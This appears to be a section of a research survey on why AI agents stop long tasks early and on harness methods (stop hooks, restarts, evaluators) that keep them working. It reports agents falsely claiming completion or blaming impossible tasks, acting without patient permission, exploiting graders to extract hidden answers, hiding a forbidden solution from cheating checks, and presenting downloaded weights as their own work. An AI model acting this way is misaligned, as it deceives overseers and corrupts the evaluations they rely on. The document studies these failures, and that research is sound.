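### Effort measured against ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as how far a model uses the abilities and resources it has to reach the goal it was given, and calculate it as

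(R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result the model would get by using its abilities fully.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. The blocks are 5 to 10 centimetres tall, and each measurement has a random error of about 10%, so a careful model measures every block several times. To estimate R*, the researchers tested how accurately the model measured blocks in a separate task, then simulated the towers it would build if it made full use of that ability. If random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated towers 17 and the model's real towers 16, the model scores 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its real towers are as tall on average as its simulated ones.

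Most of the eight models scored below 1. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. It could have measured again and had identified the need to, so this run meets both conditions for missing persistence.

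In a test that more closely resembles quitting, a tower of 15 blocks collapsed partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Models with higher goal-directedness scores generally rebuilt more, although the Gemini models did not fit this pattern. Encouragement had a limited effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its two-block towers, but they remained well below what its measuring ability allowed.

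The tasks are small and the models are old, and the method assumes that a model makes a full effort when it only has to measure. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to write briefly and finish quickly, which would compete with building an accurate tower. A low score could therefore reflect that training rather than a separate cause of early stopping.

### Goal drift

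An agent could also keep working but stop pursuing its original goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this "goal drift" in a simulated investment fund. They instructed the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then gave it news articles and stakeholder emails that favoured the opposite goal, none of which contained an order to switch.

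The drift score measures how much the share of the budget that an agent invests in line with its goal falls when the agent is put under pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. All four models drifted. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Instructions to pursue only the assigned goal reduced drift significantly. With these instructions, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns from earlier in the conversation.

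A second score measures drift through inaction. In some runs, the agent first pursued a temporary goal, then had to return to its main goal and sell the investments that no longer fit. An agent that failed to sell them had drifted, even if it made no wrong purchases.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. Under the original pressure, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the profit goal for 30 steps with almost no drift. But several drifted when they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. In the longest version with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the main goal within ten steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and spent new money accordingly, but did not sell the old investments.

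Some of this drift may come from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini drifted when its instructions didn't explicitly tell it to use the money already invested, and kept to its goal when they did. Menon and colleagues also tried a simulated emergency room and found that the effect of taking over a drifting run depended heavily on the setting.

These experiments do not directly test persistence. The simulation sends the agent a new update every quarter for a fixed number of quarters, so the agent has to keep the same goal but never has to continue without being prompted. GPT-5-mini was one of only two models that consistently kept to the profit goal after taking over from a drifting agent, yet it had the highest rate of premature termination among eight models in a later study of research tasks.

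*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that drift is a minor cause of early stopping. It found goal drift in 62 of 800 runs, about half the number that terminated prematurely. Drift can also lengthen a run. In one case, Qwen3.7-Max obtained a usable result from a simulation, decided that its measure of success was flawed, and kept rebuilding the simulation until the run ended with nothing submitted.

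### The reasons agents give for quitting

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce the results of 20 astrophysics papers, divided into 111 tasks. One task is to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions, and another is to write a program that calculates the gravitational forces between particles. Each run could last up to six hours and use up to five million tokens.

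Most runs ended well before either limit, with the agent claiming that it had finished or had met a problem it could not overcome. The median run lasted 40 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, five minutes for o3 and two minutes for o4-mini. Experts who read the records, some of whom had written the original papers, listed "lack of persistence" as one of three main kinds of failure. Agents, particularly o3 and o4-mini, often submitted early and wrongly blamed limited computing power or an impossible task. On PaperBench, some agents said that only a partial replication was wanted.

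The excuses were probably wrong. Ye and colleagues chose papers whose main results take less than six hours to compute on a workstation with one graphics processor, and they supplied intermediate data where a step would have required too much computation. The models could also do more than they usually did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 22%, but its score rose to 39% when only its best attempts counted. Part of that rise is luck, since the best of several attempts is always above the average when scores vary.

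A wrong excuse does not establish that the agent lacked persistence. Some tasks need a program that the agent must first make faster or less memory-intensive. If the first version runs too slowly, the agent has met a real obstacle but is wrong to conclude that the task is impossible. It has misjudged the task if it believes that conclusion, but a lack of persistence is the better explanation if it would have stopped anyway and merely added the excuse to its final message. The study does not distinguish between these cases or report how often agents gave each excuse.

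Longer runs did not reliably produce higher scores either. Gemini 2.5 Pro typically worked for 18 minutes and averaged 15%, slightly less than o3 scored in five minutes.

### Returning the turn to the user

Fei and colleagues ran eight combinations of model and harness on 100 research tasks taken from published papers. The agent had to form a hypothesis, search the literature, run an experiment, analyse the results, write a report and review it, all without human help. Each run had a four-hour limit.

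Experts classified the failures by first reading complete runs and grouping the problems into 45 patterns. Three of them then labelled the same 50 runs and refined the definitions until they largely agreed. An agent based on Claude Opus 5 examined the log, code, data and report from all 800 runs and wrote an analysis of each run, with evidence for every problem. A second pass matched each problem to a pattern.

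The pattern called premature termination applied to 129 runs, or 16.1%. In another 108 the analysis raised it with reservations. The rate varied widely between models:

| Model | Premature terminations in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9 |
| MiniMax M3 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 23 |
| GPT-5-mini | 44 |

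These counts are approximate. On the 50 runs that the experts had labelled, the judging agent's agreement with them was 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but that figure covers all 45 patterns together. Fei and colleagues are less confident about the group of patterns that includes premature termination, because identifying them requires judging the agent's reasoning. The judging agent also normally had to report at least 28 problems before a program would accept its analysis, which may have inflated the counts. GPT-5-mini was the only model that ran in Codex, so its high rate may be partly due to that harness.

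The study defines premature termination as giving up "at the first sign of execution friction", but its main example involves no friction. Qwen3.7-Max wrote a hypothesis and a way to test it, then stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds with the words "Ready for your next instruction." It had run no experiment, although its instructions had told it to carry out the whole investigation itself.

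The message suggests that the agent stopped because of how it was trained, rather than because it lacked persistence. Developers train chat models to do one piece of work and then let the user decide what comes next. Another run by the same model supports this reading. The agent started a forecasting job in the background, promised to check the results and asked, "What would you like me to focus on next?" No one was there to answer, and the harness killed the job. Fei and colleagues classified this ending as a failure to interact with the environment, although it closely resembles the four-turn run.

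If a chat habit causes agents to stop early, they should stop at natural points for a handover, such as the end of a stage, and address someone in their last message. This is more specific than what missing persistence would predict. GPT-5's questions in *NL2Repo-Bench* fit the prediction well, but most AutoLab self-stops do not, because they ended with a completion claim. The chat habit therefore explains some striking cases and the behavior of some models, but probably few of the stops on AutoLab.

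### Known flaws left in place

In 82.5% of the runs in Fei and colleagues' study, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and delivered the work without fixing it. This was the most common pattern in the study, and it at first looks like strong evidence that agents lack persistence. In one run, an agent reported that a simple model predicted a building's energy demand 22.4% better than a neural network. The agent noted in its review that the network had almost certainly failed to train, which made the comparison "uninterpretable". Retraining the network or adding a basic comparison would have taken one line of code, but the agent did neither and left the 22.4% figure in the opening summary.

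The instructions explain much of this. In the last stage, the agent had to reread its report as a sceptical reviewer and add a section naming the weakest point in the argument. It was not asked to repair that point, so an agent that named the flaw and stopped had followed the final instruction. A more persistent agent would have gone back to the experiment to find a sound answer, but the 82.5% also includes agents that followed the stages to the end.

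An agent can also know about a flaw while it is still working and do little to fix it. One agent had to solve six physics problems, and its score was the average over all six. It correctly identified one problem, with a score of −12.1, as the main reason its average was low. After one unsuccessful attempt on that problem, it spent the rest of its effort raising another from 0.38 to 0.79, which added only 0.07 to the average. Halving the −12.1 would have added about 1. The agent had written that the low-scoring problem was limited by its data, so it may have seen no way to improve it and turned to one where it could see a next step.

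### Finding the next step

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether agents stop because they can't see what to do next. The benchmark has 47 simulated cases based on the work of patient advocates, who help patients obtain care. In one, a patient needs a new walker. The agent must find out which insurer pays, get a prescription and order the walker from a supplier, and it needs the patient's permission before acting.

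The agent starts with only a short description and a few contacts. It learns the rest by asking clinics, insurers and others, and each answer may reveal a new contact or make a new action possible. It can take up to 150 actions and ends the case by calling a "finish" tool. After every action the harness updates a file of what the agent has learned and how many actions remain, so forgetting should have little effect. The file doesn't list the outcomes the agent must achieve. A program confirmed that every case has a safe solution that uses only information the agent can obtain.

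Fourteen models each attempted every case three times, for a total of 1,974 runs. Agents achieved all the required outcomes in 921 runs, but in 254 of those they also broke a rule, most often by acting without permission. The remaining 667 runs, 33.8% of the total, were full passes. Claude Opus 5 achieved the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs but passed fully in 52.5%.

Of the 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 (71%) ended because the agent called the finish tool with required work open, and only 219 reached the action limit. In 97% of those 744 runs, the agent had started the work, taking at least one action that could change the case. Models differed, as they did on AutoLab. Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 46 steps per case, and all 87 of its incomplete runs ended before the limit, while Inkling used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs.

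Reviewers who didn't know the model or the result read the agents' final summaries. 717 summaries clearly claimed completion, and 233 of those claims (32%) were false. The first two reviewers agreed only moderately, and other reviewers settled their disagreements. Claude Opus 5's clear claims were true 88% of the time, compared with 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

These counts limit how many of the early finishes false belief can explain. Even if all 233 false claims came from runs that the agent finished early, about two thirds of the 744 early finishes would have come without a clear claim that the case was complete. Many summaries instead described a mixture of finished and open work.

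Vasudevan and colleagues then gave two models a verified route, a sequence of steps known to solve the case. Full passes rose from 29.8% to 91.5% of runs for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. Part of the gain came from breaking fewer rules, but a full pass also requires achieving every outcome, so Gemini's incomplete runs must have fallen from 87 of 141 to at most 12, and Muse Spark's from 67 to at most 4.

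These two models almost never quit partway along the route, whereas an agent that could not keep acting on a goal still would have. Their earlier failures therefore did not come from a general inability to keep going through a long task. It is more likely that many agents stop because they have not found the next step. In the timed runs, Astra sometimes finished and then waited for the clock, which is consistent with this explanation.

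Another result counts against the idea that agents give up when they meet an obstacle. The researchers removed the delays, deadlines and misleading contacts they had added to the cases. If these obstacles had caused the quitting, more runs should have reached the required outcomes. But the share of runs that reached them fell by 7.8 percentage points for Gemini and rose by only 2.1 for Muse Spark. Some of the obstacles may have given the agents useful information, though, so removing them may also have hurt the results.

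The route experiment is an imperfect test of persistence because a route shows the agent how much work remains as well as how to proceed. It would therefore also help an agent that wrongly believed it had finished. Giving agents only the list of required outcomes would separate these effects. In SWE-CoWork, giving GPT-6 Astra all the requirements at the start raised the share of tests it passed but not the number of assignments it completed, which suggests that such a list might not be enough for an agent to finish.

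The harder objection is that an agent may fail to find the next step because it stops looking. Gemini 3.7 Flash typically had about 100 actions left, and someone in the simulation could always have provided the missing information. The models Everitt and colleagues tested also took too few measurements when they could have taken more. Giving agents the verified route removes the need to search, so it can't show whether these agents searched badly or stopped searching.

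Researchers could apply Everitt and colleagues' method by giving a fresh copy of the same model the agent's file from the moment it stopped and asking only whom to contact next and why. If the copy usually named a useful step, the original agent had the ability to continue but did not use it. If the copy could not, a lack of ability would better explain why the agent stopped.

Researchers can also look for the goal inside the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect limited ability instead of a missing goal, and tests whether information about the goal can be read from the model's internal activations. Applying the same technique when an agent stops might show whether its representation of the goal had weakened, but not whether the agent knew of a way to reach the goal.

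### Predictions for an agent told to continue

The simplest intervention is a message that tells a stopped agent to continue and adds nothing about what is wrong. The explanations predict different responses:

| Why the agent stopped | Expected response to "continue" | What should help more |
|---|---|---|
| It returned the turn, as in a chat | Starts the next stage at once | Saying at the start that nobody will reply |
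| It lost sight of the original goal | Works on something beside the point | Restating the goal |
| It knows the next step but does not keep going | Makes progress, then stops again | Repeating the message |
| It has not found the next step | Repeats checks, makes minor edits or waits | A hint or a route |
| It believes the work is complete | Repeats its claim or checks the work again | Naming what is missing |

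An agent with a chat habit and an agent with low persistence would both make progress after a first message saying that no user is present. The agent with the chat habit should then keep working, while the one with low persistence should stop again. An agent that learned a habit of stopping from short training episodes would also stop repeatedly, so the message can't distinguish that habit from low persistence.

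An agent may also infer from the message that someone has found its work inadequate, so an agent that believed it had finished might look again and find a real defect. Researchers could measure this effect by sending the same message to agents whose work is complete and recording how often they change the work and whether the changes do harm. They would also need to count new results instead of extra minutes, since an agent with no idea what to do next can keep running without making progress.

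## Making agents continue after they try to stop

Developers can keep an agent working by changing its prompts, removing its ability to stop, or starting another agent when it quits. These methods differ in what the agent sees when it tries to finish and in how much of its earlier work they preserve. Developers can use any of them without telling the agent what is wrong with its work, so the methods also test how much early stopping can be overcome just by making the agent continue.

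### From a prompt to a fresh start

In the ten-hour training task, the agent tries to stop after two hours with a model that scores 40 points. The mildest method begins before then, with the harness asking for one small step at a time instead of the whole task. The agent keeps its files and conversation, and it can still end the run.

If a run normally ends when the agent calls a submit tool, the developer can remove the tool. The agent may still write that it has finished, but this doesn't end the run, and the harness sends a message telling it to keep working until the time is up. The agent again keeps everything it has made.

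With a stop hook, the agent tries to finish in its usual way, but the harness blocks the stop. The agent then sees its own announcement that the task is complete, followed by an instruction to keep working. Its files and conversation are unchanged, except for any parts of the conversation the harness has summarised to save space.

An outer loop lets the agent stop, then issues the original task again. Anthropic mentions one version, the "Ralph Wiggum" method, in which developers use hooks or scripts to run agents through repeated cycles. With a simple script, each cycle starts a new conversation in the same folder. The new agent finds the 40-point model and the training script, but not the reasoning behind them unless the old agent left notes. It also has no message in its context saying that the work is done.

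The most drastic method is to start over. The harness stores the first result, then gives a new agent the remaining eight hours and a clean workspace, with no access to the old files or conversation. It submits whichever attempt scored higher, so the first agent's 40 points still count even if the second agent reaches only 30.

### An agent that could not quit

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports an early controlled comparison. Agents tried to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, with one graphics processor, internet access and up to 12 hours for each paper. A language model graded the attempts against lists of requirements, 8,316 in total, that the agents never saw. Agents could earn credit for partial replications.

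In the first harness, BasicAgent, the model could end its run whenever it chose. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently finished early, claiming that it had completed the whole replication or had met a problem it couldn't solve. The models could write plans with many steps but did not carry them out. Starace and colleagues therefore built IterativeAgent, which combines the two mildest methods. It removes the model's ability to end the run and prompts it to work piece by piece. They tried it with three models:

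| Model | Score with BasicAgent | Score with IterativeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

All three changes are much larger than the standard errors, which are below one point. The two models that had often quit early gained a lot, while Claude lost almost five points. Starace and colleagues think the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better. They suspect Claude might have scored above o1's 24.4% if the harness had blocked the exit without adding the new prompts, but they did not test this. Claude also had less to gain from a blocked exit, since it seldom quit early.

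The extra hours seem to have done little for o1. When Starace and colleagues gave it 36 hours instead of 12, its score rose only from 24.4% to 26.0%. On four papers, they also graded its work at intervals and compared it with attempts by people who had or were pursuing machine learning doctorates. The model led at first, but its score mostly levelled off after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. If the other papers followed the same pattern, IterativeAgent had gained most of its advantage by the end of the first hour. In that case, either o1 had been ending its BasicAgent runs within that hour, or IterativeAgent's piecemeal prompts made it work better while it ran.

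### Twelve hours with the exit blocked

ByteDance's Seed team built a stop hook into a much larger benchmark. *EdgeBench* (2026) has 134 tasks, 51 of them public, ranging from software engineering and scientific modelling to mathematical proofs and games. The harness refuses early exits and resumes a session after a crash or a lost connection, so agents can work for at least 12 hours. They can submit work as they go to a separate grader, which returns scores or other feedback. Five models attempted each task three times, and the scores below count the best submission so far:

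| Model | After 2 hours | After 6 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

GPT-5.5 was among the earliest models to quit on AutoLab. In this experiment, where a hook kept it from stopping, it gained 11.6 points between the second hour and the twelfth, including 3.9 after the sixth. The tasks and harness differ from AutoLab's, so the two results don't compare the same behaviour with and without a hook. The gains do show that the model can make use of many more hours than it usually takes.

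Later hours bring less than earlier ones. Averaged over all the tasks, the scores closely follow the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β),

where t is the working time, S_max is the highest score the agent would approach, t_mid is the time it needs to get halfway there, and β sets how steep the rise is. Suppose that t_mid is two hours and β is 1. The agent then has 50% of its eventual score after two hours, 67% after four and 80% after eight. The first extra two hours add 17 percentage points, and the next four add only 13. Individual runs are far more uneven, with long flat stretches and sudden jumps.

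In one 12-hour run, GPT-5.5 raised its score from 42.8 to 67.0 on a task that required reconstructing a published analysis of a gravitational wave from the original detector data. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. Its general changes to the signal processing eventually stopped helping. The grader's separate scores for each component then showed that the weakest part was the curves for the speed and separation of the wave's source. The agent concentrated on those and made its largest jump between the fourth and fifth hours.

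The main results in *EdgeBench* include no matching runs in which agents could stop at will, so the table can't show how much the hook added. Some agents might have kept going without the hook, given a long task and a grader that keeps returning scores.

### Runs pushed past a completion claim

*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used a stop hook with newer models and examined what happened after agents declared themselves finished. Its 25 tasks involve speeding up or improving the software that trains and runs AI models. Eleven cover a single operation and have a 12-hour limit, while the other 14 cover a component or a complete workflow and have a 24-hour limit. Six models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, attempted each task once, for 150 runs.

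In 135 of the 150 runs, the agent improved its best score in the second half of the budget. Most of these improvements were small. Among runs that already had a positive score at halfway, the median gain was 3.05%, though 33 gained more than 10%. In 51 runs, the agent set a new best score after going at least a quarter of the budget without one. Qwen 3.8 Flash, working on a method for compressing a video model's memory, stayed at 6.05 for almost seven hours before reaching 8.58.

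Three runs, which Hu and colleagues selected as examples, show the hook at work. In each, the agent declared the task complete, the hook told it to continue, and its later code changes raised the score:

| Model | Task | Score at the completion claim | Later score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Speeding up attention | 365.43 | 456.03 | 24.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Training an image generator | 40.81 | 46.53 | 14.0% |
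| GPT-6 Astra | Speeding up part of a multi-expert model | 219.28 | 235.19 | 7.3% |

DeepSeek's gain came from the ordinary engineering idea of loading data during training instead of before it. All three agents were wrong to suggest they were finished, and each could find an improvement without being told what it was. But three chosen examples can't show how often telling an agent to continue leads to an improvement, and neither can the 135 runs, because they include agents that would have worked through the second half without being told to.

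The longer runs changed which model ranked first. GPT-6 Astra led the overall ranking at a quarter of the budget, but Claude Opus 5.5 had overtaken it by the halfway point and stayed ahead.

### Continuing or starting again

A stop hook lets an agent keep what it has built and learned, which a fresh start would discard. The Seed team measured the difference for Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks. The agent averaged 43.0 points when it worked continuously for 12 hours, and 36.1 when it made six two-hour attempts from scratch and the team kept the best.

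Hu and colleagues found that whether one long run beats several short ones depends on the task. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra six tasks and compared one long run with the best of four runs a quarter as long. On single operations, the best short run reached 102.6% of the long run's score, but on complete workflows it reached only 77.3%. Perhaps an agent can rebuild a small piece of code quickly enough to make another try worthwhile, but needs much longer to understand a whole training system again.

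In both experiments, the researchers cut off agents that may still have been making progress. Zheng and colleagues examined the more relevant case, in which the agent has already quit. They used recorded runs from AutoLab and FrontierSWE. Whenever a run ended early, they followed it with another recorded run by the same model on the same task, cut that run off when the remaining time ran out, and kept the best graded result.

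Restarting this way added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE, compared with a single run under the same declared budget. The models that leave the most time unused gained the most. On AutoLab, GPT-5.5 gained 13.4 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 7.3.

Part of this gain comes from doing more work. The restarts added agent time equal to 26% of a task's budget on AutoLab and 20% on FrontierSWE. To account for this, Zheng and colleagues compared restarting with a fixed plan of several shorter runs that used the same total agent time. The two did about equally well on AutoLab, but restarting scored 9.6 points higher on FrontierSWE. A fixed plan interrupts productive runs to make room for new ones, which restarting avoids by waiting for the agent to quit.

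Restarting agents after a stretch without improvement did not work. Zheng and colleagues tried thresholds from 5% to 30% of the budget, and none beat the baselines they had tuned on the same data. When they added a restart rule for stalled agents, with a threshold of 20%, to their rule for agents that quit, the score fell by 4.6 points on AutoLab and 11.5 on FrontierSWE. A stalled agent still has its working code and the results of its failed experiments, which a fresh agent would have to produce again, and it may also have the most room to improve.

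The gains also depend on which result the harness submits. If it submitted the final state of the last attempt, restarting would score 7.7 points below a single run on AutoLab and 8.6 below on FrontierSWE. The last attempt often starts late and has little time, so it can be worse than the first. Grading only the final state of each attempt and submitting the best one gave gains of 4.8 and 3.6 points, so the harness doesn't have to grade every intermediate version.

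These estimates come from old runs and assume that a new agent behaves the same way when it has less time. That is plausible on AutoLab, where agents seldom check the clock. The estimates may be too low, because the replay sometimes ran out of recorded runs before it ran out of time. But nobody in either data set made a quitting agent continue, so the replay can't show whether a restart is better than a stop hook. On a large task, the results for continuous work suggest that a hook would often do better, if the agent can still find something useful to do.

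### What the extra work costs

Starace and colleagues estimate that one 12-hour o1 run with IterativeAgent costs $400 in model fees, or $8,000 for one run at each of the 20 papers. Grading adds about $66 per paper. Since o1's score mostly levelled off after an hour on the papers they tracked, much of that money probably did little to improve the results. Hu and colleagues used more than 10,000 hours of processor time. Restarting an agent when it quits costs comparatively little, because it adds about half an hour to a two-hour AutoLab task.

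An outer loop doesn't end on its own, so an operator needs to set a limit. *Bounded Loops* (2026) proves that a loop limited to m attempts ends after at most m, as long as each attempt ends. If each attempt costs at most $20, an operator who sets a limit of five knows before the work begins that the bill won't exceed $100. The proof doesn't guarantee that any of the five attempts will be useful.

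On tasks with a definite goal, pushing an agent to continue may not help. Coding agents often keep working after their patch is correct, even when nobody tells them to. *Termination Lag* found that these late steps are also expensive, because the text the model had to process grew by 28% to 78% between the first correct patch and the end of a typical successful run in its main experiments. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) calculated with hindsight how much an agent could have saved, without any loss of quality, by stopping when its own tests passed. For Qwen3.6-27B, the saving was 57% of the cost in one harness and 25% in another. It was at most 5% for models that rarely saw their tests pass. A hook that refused every stop would add to this waste.

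More work can also damage a good result. *Termination Lag* tracked patches after they first became correct. In 3% to 31% of runs, depending on the model and the tasks, the agent broke the patch and later repaired it. In a few other runs, the patch was still broken at the end. The worst case was Laguna-XS.2 on tasks in several programming languages, where the agent broke a correct patch in 39% of runs and failed to repair it in 8% of runs. These agents continued on their own, so the figures don't measure the effect of a hook. However, a hook would expose every finished patch to more edits. If a grader scores each version, the harness can go back to the best one. Ordinary software repairs have no such grader, so the harness may not detect that an earlier version was better.

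More work does not always improve the result. An engineer at Anthropic ran loops of 5 to 15 rounds in which Claude redesigned a web page in response to criticism. Later versions were generally better, but the engineer regularly preferred one from the middle, and the designs tended to grow more complicated over time. On one task in Infrathon, GLM 5.3 Flash took 1,715 actions and reached about 118 trillion calculations per second, while Qwen 3.8 Flash took 884 actions and reached almost 296 trillion. Qwen also once wasted effort comparing 20 versions of a program before it noticed that every test had run the same stored copy.

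The most serious risk would be that agents break rules when they have failed for hours and still can't stop. While developing EdgeBench, the Seed team saw agents exploit graders. In a task about predicting the flow behind a cylinder, one agent made more than 400 submissions and used the error reported for each to work out the hidden answers. It then submitted a table of those answers and scored a perfect 1.000, while the best honest attempt scored 0.165. In another task, an agent noticed that the cheating checks skipped one folder and moved a forbidden solution there. The team revised or removed the affected tasks and limited what agents could learn from submissions.

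Long runs give agents more chances to discover such tricks, and the cylinder case would have been impossible with only a few submissions. But this doesn't show that frustration or pressure leads agents to cheat. In Infrathon, a reviewing agent rejected a submission in which Claude Opus 5.5 had downloaded the weights of a human-made solution and presented them as its own. The submission came early in the run, so hours of failure can't explain it. The blocked software repairs described earlier are closer evidence of a link, because agents occasionally tried something unsafe after they had good reason to stop. A hook that prevents every stop would keep an agent in that situation, so it needs an exception for tasks the agent can't complete.

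### What a successful push implies

The three Infrathon examples are evidence against the most charitable explanation for an early stop, that the agent had nothing left to contribute. An agent that declares a task complete and then improves the result by a quarter had not reached the limit of the task or of its own ability.

The success of a push is limited evidence of why the agent stopped, because the first push could bring some improvement whether the cause was a chat habit, a habit learned in training, low persistence or the agent overrating its result. The number of pushes an agent needs would be more informative, and researchers could record it in any harness with a stop hook.

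Restarts provide even less evidence about the agent that quit, because a different run does the extra work. A successful restart shows that the unused time was valuable, but not that the first agent could have used it.

The cases where making an agent continue didn't help are more revealing. IterativeAgent kept o1 working for 36 hours, but o1's score hardly changed after the first hour, so stopping early can't explain its lack of progress on the papers tested. When asked to run longer, GPT-6 Astra sometimes just waited for the time to pass. Both agents had time to continue but apparently had no productive next step.

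Differences in feedback may explain part of the contrast with EdgeBench and Infrathon. Agents in those benchmarks could submit work and see its score, while the PaperBench agents never saw their requirements or their marks. In the gravitational-wave run, the agent used the component scores to decide where to look next. The later models are also far more capable than o1, so the comparison can't separate the effect of better feedback from that of better models. Running one model under the same stop hook, with and without scores, would isolate the effect of the scores. If they made most of the difference, the instruction to continue would matter mainly because it gives the agent time to use them.

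## Checking the work before accepting that it is done

A stop hook that refuses every stop makes the agent continue even when the work is finished. Instead, when the agent tries to stop, the harness can check whether the work is complete without relying on the agent's own word. It accepts the stop if the check passes. Otherwise, the agent has to continue, ideally with a description of the fault.

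Checking whether work is finished requires a definition of "complete", which a clearly defined task can supply. *StructAgent* (2026) describes a spreadsheet task in which an agent had to fill 21 cells with city names. The agent declared the task done after filling eight, and a second agent rejected the claim until all 21 were full. In a comparison run without that check, the agent left 19 cells blank and did not notice.

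Open-ended tasks have nothing comparable to count. In the ten-hour training task, a check that the model and the script work would approve stopping after two hours. Rejecting that stop would require an estimate of how much eight more hours might improve the result. Anthropic advises giving agents on long scientific runs a way to tell whether they are making progress, such as a reference program, a measurable objective or a set of tests. A measurable objective shows progress but doesn't determine when to stop. The user could set a target, such as 60 points, but would have to guess the right number. The agent could still stop early if the target were too low, and could never finish if it were too high.

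### A list of failing features

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a harness for building web applications over many sessions, each of which starts with an empty context window. Late in a project, a new session would see that earlier sessions had made progress and declare the job done. It could see the working features, but nothing in the folder showed which features were still missing.

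Anthropic's remedy was to have the first session list everything the finished application should do. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the list had more than 200 features. Each entry has a description, steps for testing the feature, and a field that records whether it passes, which starts as "false". The steps for the "new chat" button, for example, are to click the button and confirm that a new conversation opens and appears in the sidebar.

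Each later session reads the list and a log of earlier work, then picks one unfinished feature to build. Its instructions allow it to change only the pass field in the list, and only after careful testing. They also describe removing or editing tests as unacceptable.

The testing rule addresses a second fault, Claude's habit of marking features as complete without testing them properly. It would run tests on small pieces of code or send requests to the server, but fail to notice that the feature didn't work for a user. When Anthropic gave it tools to control a browser and told it to test as a user would, it found bugs that were not obvious from the code. But the tools could not show it the browser's own alert boxes, and features that relied on those boxes tended to have more bugs.

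Anthropic gives no figures for how often sessions declared the project finished with and without the list, so the size of the effect is unknown. The session that builds a feature also decides whether it passes, and only an instruction stops it from changing the rest of the file. Anthropic chose JSON, a structured data format, because models were less likely to overwrite it than ordinary text. In their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Anthropic employees Prabaker and Wilson (2026) also warn that a list of hundreds of features, written before any code exists, could force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions.

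### Planner, generator and evaluator

Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) divides the work among three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product description. The planner leaves out most technical detail so that an early mistake doesn't spread to every later stage. A generator builds the application, and an evaluator uses it in a browser and grades it.

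Before each stage, the generator proposes what it will build and how to test it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal until the two agree. For one stage, the level editor of a game-making program, they agreed on 27 criteria. The evaluator grades product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, and the stage fails if any grade falls below its threshold.

The evaluator has its own instructions and its own context window, so it does not begin with the generator's reasoning about why the work is good. Prabaker and Wilson add that an evaluator can reject a design more easily than the agent that has already put a lot of work into it. Separation alone did not make the evaluator strict, because it is also a language model, and Anthropic found that it still tended to be generous towards work by language models. But making a separate evaluator sceptical proved much easier than making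 a generator critical of its own work.

Early evaluators tested superficially and dismissed real faults they had found. Over several rounds, an engineer read their logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with, and rewrote the instructions to correct them. The evaluator's strictness therefore came largely from his judgment of web applications, and might need retuning for other kinds of work.

The best-known comparison began with a one-sentence request for a program for making retro video games. Claude Opus 4.5 working alone finished in 20 minutes and cost $9. Its program looked plausible, but the characters in the game did not respond to the controls. The three agents took six hours and cost $200, and their game was playable. Each design was run only once, and the person who built the harness judged the results. The planner had also expanded the request to 16 features, so the comparison doesn't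 show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator and how much from the planner.

A later run, in which Claude Opus 4.6 built a music production program, shows the evaluator's work more clearly because Anthropic published the cost of each phase. The generator worked for two hours and seven minutes and cost $71.08 before it handed over the program. The evaluator found that several central functions appeared in the interface but didn't work. For example, users couldn't move the music clips shown on the timeline. After a second round of building, the evaluator found a record button that switched on and off without recording anything.

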